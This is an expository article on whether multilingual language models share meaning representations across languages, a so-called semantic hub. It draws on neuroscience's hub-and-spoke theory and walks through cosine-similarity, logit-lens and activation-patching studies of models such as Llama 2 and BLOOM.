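# Semantic hubs in language models: units and representations shared across concepts and languages

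## What a semantic hub is and what would count as evidence for one

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, and most current ones handle many languages with a single set of parameters. Such a model receives the English word "cat", the French "chat" and the German "Katze" as three different strings. It may map all three to one internal representation of the animal, or it may hold three unrelated representations. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) asks almost this question, using "cat" and "chat" as its example. Researchers who favour the first answer speak of a semantic hub, a stage of processing where inputs with the same meaning have similar representations, whatever their language or data type, and later computation uses those representations. The second condition is needed because a similarity that later layers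 didn't use would be a by-product of training rather than a hub.

The term comes from neuroscience, and Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, carried it over to language models.

### The hub-and-spoke theory of the brain

A person's knowledge of cats includes how they look, how they sound, what fur feels like and what the animal is called. One view holds that the concept is only these pieces, each in its own region of the cortex and all wired to one another. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* (Lambon Ralph, 2014) traces this view back more than a century to Meynert and Wernicke. The hub-and-spoke theory calls these pieces spokes and adds a hub in the anterior temporal lobes, which are at the front of the temporal lobes on both sides of the head. In *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition*, Lambon Ralph, Jefferies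 and colleagues describe this hub as transmodal, meaning that it belongs to no single sense and mediates between all of them, and as encoding how similar things are in meaning. The theory includes a hub because surface resemblance is a poor guide to meaning. Scallops and prawns are both shellfish but look nothing alike, and a coffee pot can be glass, porcelain or copper.

The main evidence comes from semantic dementia, a progressive disease in which the anterior temporal lobes waste away. Patients lose knowledge of things whether they read or hear about them, see them, hear them, smell them or touch them, and the loss shows equally in what they say, write and draw. Patients with word deafness, by contrast, fail to understand a spoken word but know all about the same thing when they read its name or see a picture of it. This suggests that semantic dementia damages the knowledge itself rather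 than one route to it. Perception, short-term memory, memory for everyday events and simple knowledge of numbers hold up well in semantic dementia. Concepts fade gradually instead of disappearing one at a time, and patients lose "poodle" before "dog", and "dog" before "animal".

Experiments on healthy people support the same conclusion. Briefly disrupting the anterior temporal lobe with magnetic stimulation slows the naming of animals and man-made objects equally. Stimulating a parietal region that codes how to handle things slows only the naming of man-made objects, chiefly those one can manipulate. Lambon Ralph and colleagues also point out that equally demanding tasks unrelated to meaning do not engage the anterior temporal lobes.

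The hub theory is disputed. Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, say it is controversial how the brain binds the pieces into one concept, and *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* reviews several accounts that do without a hub. Simulated damage has not settled the matter. Rogers and colleagues trained a small network with a hub layer between its spokes, and damaging that layer reproduced the core features of semantic dementia. Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, deleted hidden neurons from a simpler network with linear outputs and found that broad and fine distinctions were lost together. Patients lose fine distinctions first, but the network did so only when it was retrained after each deletion, so what a damaged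 system loses depends on how it adapts as well as on how it was organised. With 200 rounds of retraining, error relative to a naive network was zero on the broadest distinctions and 62.5 per cent on the finest; without retraining, the figures were 58 and 80 per cent.

The theory is about the senses and barely covers languages, but *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) cites a brain-imaging study of Dutch–English bilinguals in which researchers used activity in the left anterior temporal lobe to classify spoken animal names across the two languages. The hub is also graded. Its centre serves all kinds of knowledge equally, while parts with stronger connections to vision contribute somewhat more to visual tasks. A hub in a language model could likewise be biased towards some languages and still be a hub.

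### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta on which much of the early work relied, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, and Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, write the step as

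h_i^(j) = h_i^(j−1) + f_j(h_1^(j−1), …, h_i^(j−1)),

where i is the token's position, j is the layer and f_j is that layer's computation. The running sum is the residual stream.

The function f_j contains two operations, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions, so the state for "it" can take up information from the state for "cat" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, passes these through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is the activation of one neuron, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns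 the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so researchers can compare them, copy one from one run of the model into another, or use the logit lens, which applies the unembedding early to see which tokens a middle-layer state is closest to. Besides neurons, researchers examine single coordinates of the hidden state and features. A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to one describable property, and it is usually found by a trained decomposition. "Unit" here means any of these. Hidden states exist only while the model processes a text, so where the weights store a concept is a separate question.

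### Three claims under one name

The term "semantic hub" can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It can mean a shared space in which many units jointly represent a meaning in the same way for every language. It can mean a single unit that represents one concept, such as CAT, in many languages. Or it can mean a single unit that is used for many concepts.

A shared space does not imply that single units stand for concepts. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, that "cat", "chat" and "Katze" all produced (2, 1), and that "dog", "chien" and "Hund" all produced (−1, 2). The languages would share their representations perfectly, but both numbers would be nonzero for both animals, so neither would stand for just one. Rotating the space can turn cat into (√5, 0) and dog into (0, √5), so that each number belongs to one animal. Rotation preserves all lengths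 and angles, so no measure of similarity between whole vectors can distinguish the two arrangements. Only examining the units can show whether a real model has units that each stand for one concept. Counts of shared neurons provide partial evidence. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports that the proportion of neurons shared between languages rises markedly in the middle layers. But two languages can use the same set of neurons for a concept without any single neuron standing for it.

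A unit can be shared across languages without being shared across concepts. For example, a neuron could respond to cats in thirty languages and to nothing else. A unit shared across concepts has to respond to several meanings, which might be related (cats, dogs, hamsters) or have nothing in common. The related case fits the idea of a hub, since the unit would then represent something the meanings share. A unit could also respond to hundreds of concepts in English but to none of them in French.

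The brain theory supports the first claim most. It does not require a dedicated cell for a concept such as cats, and concepts fade gradually in semantic dementia, as one would expect if many cells jointly represent each concept.

A unit that is active on every input is not a hub, though it can look like an extreme case of the third claim, the junction through which everything passes. If we add a third number to the toy hidden states and set it to 10 for every word in every language, that number carries no information about whether the text mentions a cat or a dog. Removing it might still wreck the model's output, because later layers may depend on it. The constant also distorts measurements, raising the cosine similarity between cat and dog (the cosine of the angle between the vectors, 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle) from 0 to 0.95.

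### The rival pictures

*When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises the usual account of multilingual processing in three stages: the model maps the input language into a shared concept space, processes concepts there, and maps the result to the output language. Researchers disagree about the middle stage.

On one rival view, there is no shared stage. Each language has its own subspace (a set of directions reserved for it), and the model processes French in the French directions and German in the German ones. The hidden states for "chat" and "Katze" (both "cat") should then be no more alike than those for "chat" and "Hund" ("dog"). This comparison has to use the hidden states as they are, because if both subspaces arranged animals in the same pattern, an experimenter could train a mapping between them and find a correspondence that the model itself doesn't use. If this view is right, later layers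 will also be unable to use a hidden state taken from a French run and placed in a German one.

One test for separate subspaces is whether the input language can still be identified from the middle layers. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, used this test on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament through it in Spanish, Portuguese and French, averaged the states for each language, and checked which average each sentence was closest to. They found that 98 or 99 per cent of sentences were closest to the average of their own language in each of layers 1, 8 and 16. This is good evidence against a layer with no information about the input language, but weaker evidence against a shared representation of meaning, because on a third picture a layer can contain both kinds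 of information.

That picture treats the hidden state as a sum,

z = z_concept + z_language,

with the two parts in directions at right angles to each other. Dumas and colleagues use this as their example of how a model could vary concept and language independently. Suppose it holds exactly, and average over many sentences with the same content in each language. The concept parts average to the same vector everywhere, so the language averages differ only in z_language. The squared distance from a Spanish sentence to the Portuguese average is then its squared distance to the Spanish average plus the squared difference between the two language parts, and the second term is always positive. Every sentence sits closest to its own language, however small the language part is and however completely the model shares the concepts. The same result follows for the cosine distance that Martins and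 Dunn used, once one subtracts the overall mean. Near-perfect language identification is thus compatible with both pictures.

Unlike an entangled representation, the sum lets one change either part without changing the other. Replacing z_language should make the model express the same concept in another language. Averaging the states for "cat", "chat" and "Katze" preserves the concept part and blends the language parts, so later layers should still be able to use the result. If concept and language were entangled, Dumas and colleagues argue, the average would be an incoherent mixture that the model could do little with.

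Mathewson fitted the additive formula to the encoder of NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, using 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. For words presented on their own, the concept term accounted for 44.7 per cent of the variance and the language term for 25.7 per cent. Subtracting the language term raised the ratio of distances between concepts to distances within a concept from 1.15 to 2.46, where chance would give about 1. Neither term accounts for the remaining 30 per cent or so, which could partly reflect how individual languages shape particular concepts. The additive formula is a good first approximation for this model, whose training for translation strongly favours such a structure.

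The remaining alternative is that the model translates into a pivot language, usually English because English dominates the training text. It would turn "chat" into something equivalent to the English word, work on that, and translate back at the end. Averaging across languages cannot provide evidence against this view, because if every language ends up in the same English state, the average is that state. The logit lens alone cannot distinguish a true pivot from a concept space that belongs to no language but lies nearer to English words, since middle-layer states would read as English in both cases. Wendler and colleagues interpreted their own results as showing such a concept space.

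A literal pivot makes a stronger prediction, that the middle state for French input should match the state the model has when it reads English, with no trace of French left. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied two kinds of probe to the same hidden states. The raw logit lens decoded the states into words, and a cluster probe identified which language's cluster of states they lay in. On open-ended exam questions, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the cluster probe did, while the cluster probe assigned more to the languages of the task. The gap was widest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. This result fits poorly with a literal pivot but does not rule it out, because a cluster can partly reflect script or tokenisation. Another test uses words that are ambiguous in English. French "printemps" (the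 season) and "ressort" (the coil) are both "spring" in English, but German has separate words for them. A model that passed through the bare English word would sometimes confuse the two when translating from French into German, whereas a shared concept space would not cause that confusion.

### Four tests for the evidence

Claims about hubs have to pass four tests, and the neuroscience suggests most of them.

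Similarity has to exceed a baseline. High cosine similarity between translations means little by itself, because transformer states tend to crowd into a narrow cone where everything resembles everything else. The constant in the toy example had this effect. The remedy is to ask whether a sentence is closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in the translation's language:

sim(sentence, translation) > sim(sentence, unrelated sentence in the same language as the translation).

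Both comparisons cross the same language boundary, so a difference between languages cannot by itself produce the result. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) applies a control of this sort to English and Mandarin by shuffling the sentence pairs. In GPT-2, an older model trained mainly on English, true pairs shared barely more concepts than shuffled pairs. The difference was larger in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models. Shared spelling, names and digits can also make translations look alike, so comparisons between languages with different scripts are stronger evidence than comparisons of similarly spelled words such as "cat" and "chat". When Mathewson restricted the comparison to languages in entirely different scripts, the corrected ratio was 2.60, so spelling cannot explain it.

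The similarity or activation also has to be selective for meaning. Translations share a topic, a length and often punctuation, and any of these could make two states similar. Better controls keep the words and change the meaning, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". To test a single unit, the experimenter needs a wide sample of texts in which the concept does not occur, to check that the unit is inactive on them and rule out units that are always active. Brain researchers made the equivalent check by comparing against hard tasks that do not involve meaning.

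A hub should also have a causal effect on the model's output. A representation can correlate with meaning without affecting the output, so experimenters have to change it and measure the result. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another; ablation switches a unit off or fixes it at an average value; steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden state. The effect should be specific. Ablating a hub unit for cats should impair the model's text about cats in every language but not its text about trains, and an equally large random change should not do the same. *When Meanings Meet* observes that many neuron analyses identified shared components without testing whether they had a causal effect. Ablation has an advantage over studies of patients because the model's weights stay fixed during the experiment, so relearning cannot obscure the result.

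Finally, the finding has to hold across languages, including pairs that leave English out. If French and Chinese representations each resembled English ones but not each other, the model would connect both languages to English without having a representation common to all three. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that hidden states for parallel questions in Llama 3 8B drew together in the middle layers, but Japanese and Korean did not converge fully with the rest, while Dutch and Italian stayed close to English. An experiment limited to Dutch, Italian and English would have missed this incomplete convergence. However, the plots used to compare the languages kept only the two main axes of variation, so they may misrepresent the distances.

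## Comparing hidden states across languages and reading them as words

Researchers can look for a shared stage in two ways without changing anything inside the model. They can measure how similar the hidden states are for a sentence and its translation, or they can use the logit lens to turn a hidden state into words and see which language the words belong to. Both methods can show in which layers the hidden states for different languages become more similar, but neither can establish a causal effect. The logit lens has led to a dispute over whether multilingual models "think in English".

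### Cosine similarity between translations

To compare two languages, a researcher runs a sentence and its translation through the model separately, takes one hidden state from each run at the same layer, and computes their cosine similarity. The researcher averages this score over many translation pairs, then subtracts the average for sentences that are not translations of each other. If English and Chinese translations average 0.90 and unrelated English and Chinese sentences average 0.82, only the 0.08 difference can be attributed to shared meaning.

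Unrelated sentences score so high because all states share a common component, like the constant in the cat and dog example. Suppose every state has length 1 and is the sum of a common vector, identical for all sentences, and its own part, at right angles to the common vector. If the own parts of unrelated sentences are also at right angles to one another, the common vector contributes the whole 0.82, which leaves each own part a squared length of 0.18. Translations score 0.08 higher because of their own parts, so the cosine between those parts is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. The raw 0.90 overstates this moderate resemblance, and the difference of 0.08 understates it. The difference also depends on the size of the common vector. If that vector contributed only 0.50, the same cosine of 0.44 would produce a difference of 0.22. A rise in the difference from one layer to the next can therefore mean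 that translations have become more alike, or only that the common component has shrunk.

Wu and colleagues ran this test on 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences, using four models of seven or eight billion parameters. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were trained mostly on English text, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a relatively balanced mix of languages. They added "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, to the end of each sentence, because the models tended to switch back to their dominant language once a sentence was complete. They then took the hidden state at the last token, where attention can draw on the whole sentence. In all four models, the states for translations were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, and the difference was greatest in the middle layers.

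A Chinese news story and its translation may share names and digits that unrelated stories don't, so subtracting the baseline doesn't remove their effect. Wu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they compared English sentences with a formal notation for who did what to whom. They took 2,233 sentences with two names each and swapped the names in the notation, which changed the meaning but kept the words. The sentence was still more similar to the correct notation than to the swapped one, except in BLOOM, where the result was little better than chance. They didn't run this check on the Chinese translations. The similarity in BLOOM may therefore depend more on topic and shared strings than it does in the other three models.

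### The geometry of a translation model

Mathewson's study of NLLB-200 covers far more languages and measures several of these confounds. His main score for a concept is the average cosine similarity between its hidden states over all pairs of languages. To correct for states that all point in similar directions, he subtracted the overall mean and removed the directions in which the states varied most. Removing one such direction lowered the average score from 0.72 to 0.59, and removing ten lowered it only to 0.56. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the common directions had mainly inflated the overall level of similarity.

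When Mathewson placed each foreign word in the English sentence "I saw a ___ near the river", the average score rose from 0.45 for isolated words to 0.58, and the share of variance due to language fell to 3.8 per cent, about a seventh of its value without the sentence. Attention had added the same English context to every state, so any test that puts words from different languages into one shared sentence will make them look more alike.

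Spelling matters more for some words than for others. Recent international words such as "coffee", "radio" and "internet" scored 0.89 before correction, against 0.80 for the basic vocabulary, and their spellings were twice as similar across languages. Among the 101 basic concepts, however, spelling similarity explained only 1.2 per cent of the variation in scores across 92 languages that use the Latin alphabet. "Night" scored highest, at 0.91, and "louse" lowest, at 0.12. Words for people averaged 0.77 and pronouns 0.45, perhaps because languages divide up pronouns differently. Some, for example, have two words for "we", depending on whether the listener is included.

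Mathewson tracked the states for 39 languages through all 12 layers of the encoder. The score rose from 0.35 after the first layer to 0.86 after the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 after the last. Over the four layers before the peak, the distance between different languages' versions of a concept fell by 43 per cent, while the distance between different concepts stayed almost the same, so the states were not all crowding together. In the last layer, both distances grew by nearly half.

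In the shared space, two concepts also tend to be closer together if some languages use one word for both, as some do for bark and skin. Pairs that share a word in at least three language families had an average similarity of 0.37, against 0.29 for pairs that never share one. The gap persisted when Mathewson counted only the languages with two different words for the pair. English, for instance, has separate words for bark and skin, but the model places them closer together than most pairs. This doesn't prove that the model learned the link from languages with one word for both, since people may give two things one name because they are alike.

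Finally, languages with little training text fit the common arrangement less well. The 40 major national languages in the sample had an average cosine distance of 0.24 from the other languages, compared with 0.30 for the 95 languages with less text available.

### Reading a state with the logit lens

Cosine tests show that two states are alike but not what either represents. The logit lens gives a partial answer. It normalises a middle-layer state h and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U, which contains one vector u_t for each token t. The softmax function then gives each token the probability

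P(t | h) = softmax(U h)_t = exp(u_t · h) / Σ_s exp(u_s · h),

where the sum runs over all tokens s. The highest probability goes to the token whose vector has the largest product with h.

A toy example shows how a lens reading can leave out part of a hidden state. Let the token "flower" have the vector (1, 0, 0) and its Chinese equivalent 花 the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). The first number stands roughly for the concept and the second for Chinese. A middle-layer state of (3, 1, 10) gives "flower" a score of 3 and 花 a score of 2.6, so the lens outputs "flower". A later state of (3, 3, 0) gives them 3 and 4.2, so the lens outputs 花. The middle state is only somewhat nearer to the English word than to the Chinese one, so the reading doesn't mean that the state is the English word. The state's largest number, the 10, doesn't affect either score because both token vectors have a 0 in that position, but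 later layers could still use it.

Wendler and colleagues applied the lens to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English makes up 89.7 per cent of the training text and Chinese 0.13 per cent. They designed three kinds of prompt in which the next word was obvious and clearly belonged to one language. The translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. The repetition prompt has the same layout but gives each Chinese word twice, so the model only has to copy the last one. The cloze prompt gives two solved examples and then describes a word for the model to fill in, as in "A '___' is used to play sports like soccer and basketball".

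For the repetition and cloze prompts, Wendler and colleagues found 139 Chinese words in the vocabulary that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so the lens probability of each version could be read directly. They also tested 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, after discarding any that began with the same token as the English word, because that token would have counted for both languages. French "photographier", for example, begins with the token "photo".

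In the translation and cloze tests, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle and then declined, while the Chinese word's overtook it and rose steeply over the last five layers. Wendler and colleagues distinguished three phases in the largest model, which has 80 layers. Up to layer 40, the lens spread its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. From layer 41 to 70, it concentrated on a few tokens, with the English version of the right answer ahead. From layer 71 onwards, the Chinese word led. Mistral 7B, from another developer, showed the same pattern.

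It would be natural to conclude that Llama 2 uses English as a literal pivot. Wendler and colleagues rejected this reading because most of a middle-layer state lies in directions that hardly affect the choice of token, like the 10 in the toy example. They measured this with a quantity they call token energy,

E(h)² = (average of cos²(u_t, h) over all tokens t) / (average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens).

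A typical token vector has an energy of about 1. The energy of the largest model's hidden states stayed near 0.2 until about layer 70, then rose to about 0.3. Wendler and colleagues inferred that the middle layers work with concepts, and that English words lie nearer to those concepts because the model has seen so much English. On this account, the model pivots through concepts that are closer to English, rather than through English words themselves. Low energy is weak evidence for this by itself, since energy reaches only 0.3 even in the last layers, where the model chooses a token.

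Chinese was an exception in the repetition test, because its probability rose together with that of English instead of after it. Wendler and colleagues suggested that tokenisation was the cause. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian words, and the intermediate English stage seemed weaker when a language had its own tokens. Their Estonian results fit this explanation poorly. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian behaved like Chinese in the repetition test and overtook English in the middle layers.

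A more refined method, the tuned lens, trains a separate mapping for each layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's states. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because, when the output is Chinese, the mapping learns to turn an English-like state into the Chinese word, which would erase the signal they were looking for.

### Chinese-dominant and balanced models

Word lists are an artificial kind of text, and Llama 2 is one family of models. Wu and colleagues therefore stated the pattern as a general hypothesis with two parts. The first is the one that the cosine test checks. The second concerns words. Let h be the middle-layer state for a text in some other language, and let u_dominant and u_input be the token vectors for the next word in the model's dominant language and in the language of the text. The hypothesis predicts that

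u_dominant · h > u_input · h.

When an English-dominant model reads Chinese text meaning "This paper is so hard to", its middle-layer state should be closer to "write" than to 写, the Chinese word for "write". The lens formula has the same denominator for both words, so the closer word is the one with the higher lens probability.

Wu and colleagues tested the second part on Llama 3 with 1,000 passages from the Chinese Wikipedia. They kept only positions where the next token was a complete Chinese word whose English dictionary translation was also a single token. This excluded many positions and left mostly common, short words. In the early layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English translation did better than chance. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, the English word did better than the Chinese one.

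They also estimated the overall language of the lens output. For every token, they calculated how strongly it indicates each language, using its frequency in web text in that language, and then averaged these values, weighted by the lens probabilities. Across 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, the Llama models' middle layers produced mainly English tokens when the input was Chinese. When Baichuan-2 processed English, its middle layers were instead closer to Chinese tokens, and English dominated only at the end. The language of the middle layers therefore depends on which language makes up most of a model's training data, not on anything specific to English.

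BLOOM's middle layers had no clear language, and the closest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Yet BLOOM had passed the cosine test, with translations more alike than unrelated sentences, so a shared representation can exist where the lens finds no readable words. The lens measures how close a state lies to the vocabulary of some language. Shared representations are readable in a model with one dominant language because they happen to lie near that language's words, but in a balanced model they may not lie near the words of any language. An unreadable middle layer is therefore not evidence against a hub, and finding English words in the middle of Llama does not imply that a hub has to be made of English. The argument would be stronger with a different model, since BLOOM came close to failing the stricter test with swapped names.

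Wu and colleagues found similar patterns for arithmetic, code, images and sound. They also used English words to steer the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text.

### Points that are close to everything

The lens gives some words high probability regardless of the text. Wu and colleagues found this when they used the lens to predict the role of the next person in an English sentence: agent (the one who acts), recipient or theme. In Llama 3, the word "agent" had the highest lens probability in almost every case, whatever the right answer was. The right role ranked first only after they subtracted each word's average probability.

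Splitting the score shows where such a preference comes from. If m is the average hidden state at a layer, then

u_t · h = u_t · m + u_t · (h − m).

The second term depends on the text, but the first is a fixed bonus that token t receives on every input. Tokens that are frequent in training are likely to have a large bonus, because predicting them is often correct. Most of these tokens are English in an English-dominant model and Chinese in a Chinese-dominant one, so the reversal in Baichuan-2 could come from this bonus or from concepts that lean toward the dominant language.

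Some results are less vulnerable to this bias than others. A fixed bonus can't explain why "flower" appears after "fleur" and "mountain" after "montagne", since each word gets the same bonus in both prompts, so the states clearly contain information about the concept. But the bonus could decide whether "flower" or 花 comes first, and the claim about English depends on that comparison. The estimate of the overall language is the most vulnerable, because it sums probabilities over the whole vocabulary, including common tokens unrelated to the answer. Subtracting each token's average score, as Wu and colleagues did for the three roles, would remove the bonus.

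Geometry produces a similar effect among the hidden states. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points are often among the nearest neighbours of a very large number of others. Mathematicians call this hubness, and it is unrelated to semantic hubs. For any point x in a collection with mean m, the average squared distance from x to the collection is |x − m|² + V, where V is the collection's variance. Points near the mean are therefore closer to the others on average. This seldom matters in two or three dimensions, because distances between points vary so much. With thousands of dimensions, the distances become nearly equal, and being slightly closer on average can decide which point is nearest.

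Hubness can be mistaken for a semantic hub. If a hidden state's nearest neighbours are sentences from thirty languages, the state may represent a meaning they share, or it may just lie near the middle of the cloud of hidden states. Checking how often it is also near sentences on other subjects would distinguish the two. The cosine test is less affected by hubness because it uses the difference between two averages. If one Chinese sentence is close to every English sentence, its similarity to its true translation and to unrelated sentences rises equally, so the effect cancels. It doesn't cancel in tests that count how often the true translation is the nearest sentence, unless the researcher first corrects for each sentence's average similarity to the rest.

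### Whether models think in English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models choose the important words in a space centred on English and then translate them, rather than using a concept space that belongs to no language. Unlike Wendler and colleagues, they had models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, 720 per model, and checked whether each word's English equivalent showed up in the lens readings. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but the French articles did not.

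The share of Mandarin words that passed through English was 71 per cent in Gemma 2 27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral 8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B and 41 per cent in Aya 23 35B. Schut and colleagues list these models as trained on one, five, eight and 23 languages respectively, so the share fell as the number of training languages rose. Aya relied on English least despite having half as many parameters as Llama 3.1, which does not fit their suggestion that small models may rely on English more. The Mandarin figures also exclude words spelled the same in both languages, such as Dutch "water", where the lens cannot distinguish the English word from the Dutch one.

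Nouns and verbs often appeared in English, while articles and prepositions rarely did in Llama and Aya. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that function words stay in the language of the text. The result fits a concept space just as well. French "du", for example, means "of the" in one sentence and "some" in another, depending on French grammar, so there is hardly a common concept that could appear as an English word.

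Their other main argument comes from steering. They built a vector for a topic by subtracting one average hidden state from another, such as the state for "hate" from the state for "love", and added it to the model's hidden states as it generated text. Vectors made from English sentences brought the topic into the text more often than vectors made from sentences in the language of the text. They argue that vectors from every language would work equally well if the concept space were universal.

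That conclusion doesn't follow. A steering vector is estimated from a few sentences, and it contains the concept plus whatever else those sentences have in common. If the model represents English more precisely, an English vector will contain less of this noise and match the shared concept more closely, even if the model's representation of that concept isn't specific to any language. Mathewson's finding that widely used languages lie closer to the rest makes this plausible, although it comes from a different kind of model. Schut and colleagues also report that vectors for the same topic were quite similar across languages, apart from a component specific to each language.

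One of their experiments even supports the shared space. They took the hidden states for "The capital of Canada is" in English and Dutch and mixed them in varying proportions. If a hidden state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, every mixture keeps the whole Ottawa part, so the model should still name the right city and only the language of the answer should change. Accuracy did hold up, moving between its levels for English and Dutch, although the models tended to answer in English.

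The two camps therefore agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both find English words in the middle layers and representations that languages share. Schut and colleagues think the remaining difference comes partly from the tasks, since predicting one obvious next word differs from open-ended writing, and partly from the gap between the concepts a model encodes and those it uses when it writes. A lean towards English is compatible with a hub, so it doesn't settle the disagreement by itself. The more important question is whether English changes what the model works out or only how an observer reads it.

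### Models with more than one dominant language

Models trained on large amounts of Japanese allow a test of what happens when English is not the only major training language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares three models of 13 billion parameters. Llama 2 was trained on almost no Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 after further training on 100 billion tokens, 90 per cent of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. Many Japanese words take several tokens, so Zhong and colleagues extended the lens to whole words. They took the probability of the first token at a given layer, fed that token to the model, took the probability of the second at the same layer, and multiplied the results.

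In tests on 166 words, Llama 2 passed through English before giving Japanese answers. Swallow had both English and Japanese in its middle layers, while LLM-jp had almost only Japanese when it copied Japanese words or filled in gaps. Neither Japanese model was meant to learn Chinese or French. In LLM-jp's middle layers, Japanese was more probable than English when the answer was Chinese, and English was more probable when the answer was French. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such a model has two internal languages and uses the one more closely related to the output language. Swallow did not fit this pattern when translating between French and Chinese, since Japanese was more probable for French answers than for Chinese ones.

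Shared tokens could explain part of this pattern. Zhong and colleagues selected words that Chinese and Japanese write differently, but in their example, "principle", the Japanese 原則 and the Chinese 原则 begin with the same character. French "principe" and English "principle" also share their first seven letters. If the tokeniser splits such words, a model about to write the Chinese word also raises the probability of the Japanese one. Wendler and colleagues had removed words that shared a first token from their European lists for this reason.

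Zhong and colleagues also looked at whether the internal language influences content. They put together a small set of questions whose answers differ by country, such as the month in which the school year starts (April in Japan). They report that the middle layers first produced answers that fit the culture of the internal language, and that later layers moved to the answer appropriate to the language of the question. If this holds up on a larger set, the lean towards a dominant language affects facts as well as vocabulary.

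*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. Llama and Mistral models did so in most languages, with Arabic as an exception. The paper concludes that models are "locally monolingual" and rely on the input language for internal processing too. Better answers in the original language are weak evidence for this, because translation can make a question less clear, and a local name may be harder to recognise outside its usual spelling. Both problems would also affect a model with a shared concept space.

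*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the lens to compare two models, CAT-Thinking and Swallow, on science questions in Japanese, problems from a 2026 mathematics competition and programming tasks. In the last layer, CAT-Thinking's preference for Japanese tokens was close to 1 on every task, while Swallow's stayed between 0 and 0.16. In the middle layers, Swallow had the stronger preference for Japanese on the science questions, and CAT-Thinking had a slightly stronger one on the mathematics and programming tasks. The language a model is about to write in therefore doesn't reliably predict the language the lens finds in the middle layers, and the language found there can change with the task even within one model.

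## Moving hidden states from one language to another

Two hidden states can be similar in ways that don't affect the model's output. Suppose the states for "chat" and "Katze" have the same first two numbers, but every later layer uses only the third. Their cosine similarity would be high, and the logit lens might decode both as "cat", but changing the shared numbers wouldn't change the output. Wu and colleagues therefore followed their similarity measurements with causal tests.

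### Patching and steering

Activation patching needs two prompts, a source and a target. The experimenter runs the model on the source prompt and saves the hidden state at one position and layer. During the run on the target prompt, the saved state replaces the target's own state:

h_i^(j)(T) = h_k^(j)(S),

where j is the layer, i is a position in the target prompt T and k is a position in the source prompt S. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the answer now follows the source prompt, the copied state contained the relevant information and later layers could use it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the two states may have contained the same information or later layers may get it from another position.

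Patching replaces the target's entire state at a position with the source's, while steering adds a vector to the target's state. If the target state is (1, 4) and the source state is (3, 0), patching produces (3, 0), whereas steering with the vector (2, 0) produces (3, 4). Steering can aim at one property, but the result may be a state that the model never produces on its own. Patching avoids this problem because the model computed the inserted state itself.

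### The output language changes before the word

Dumas and colleagues patched Llama 2 7B while it translated single words. Each prompt gave five words with their translations and then a sixth word to translate. It ended with the name of the output language and an opening quotation mark, so the model's next token began its translation. In the main experiment, the source prompt translated from German to Italian and the target prompt from French to Chinese, with a different word in each. If the source word means "book" and the target word means "lemon", there are four possible answers, because the model could express either concept in Italian or Chinese.

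Dumas and colleagues measured the probability of each answer by looking up all the words for the concept in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and adding up the probabilities of their first tokens. For example, French "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" count as correct for "shop". They left out pairs of concepts whose words shared a first token. This gave 200 pairs of prompts with 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts.

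They copied the state at the final quotation mark, one layer at a time. The layers are numbered 0 to 31. When they patched any layer up to 11, the model still answered 柠檬, Chinese for "lemon". From layer 12 it answered "limone", Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 16 it answered "libro", Italian for "book".

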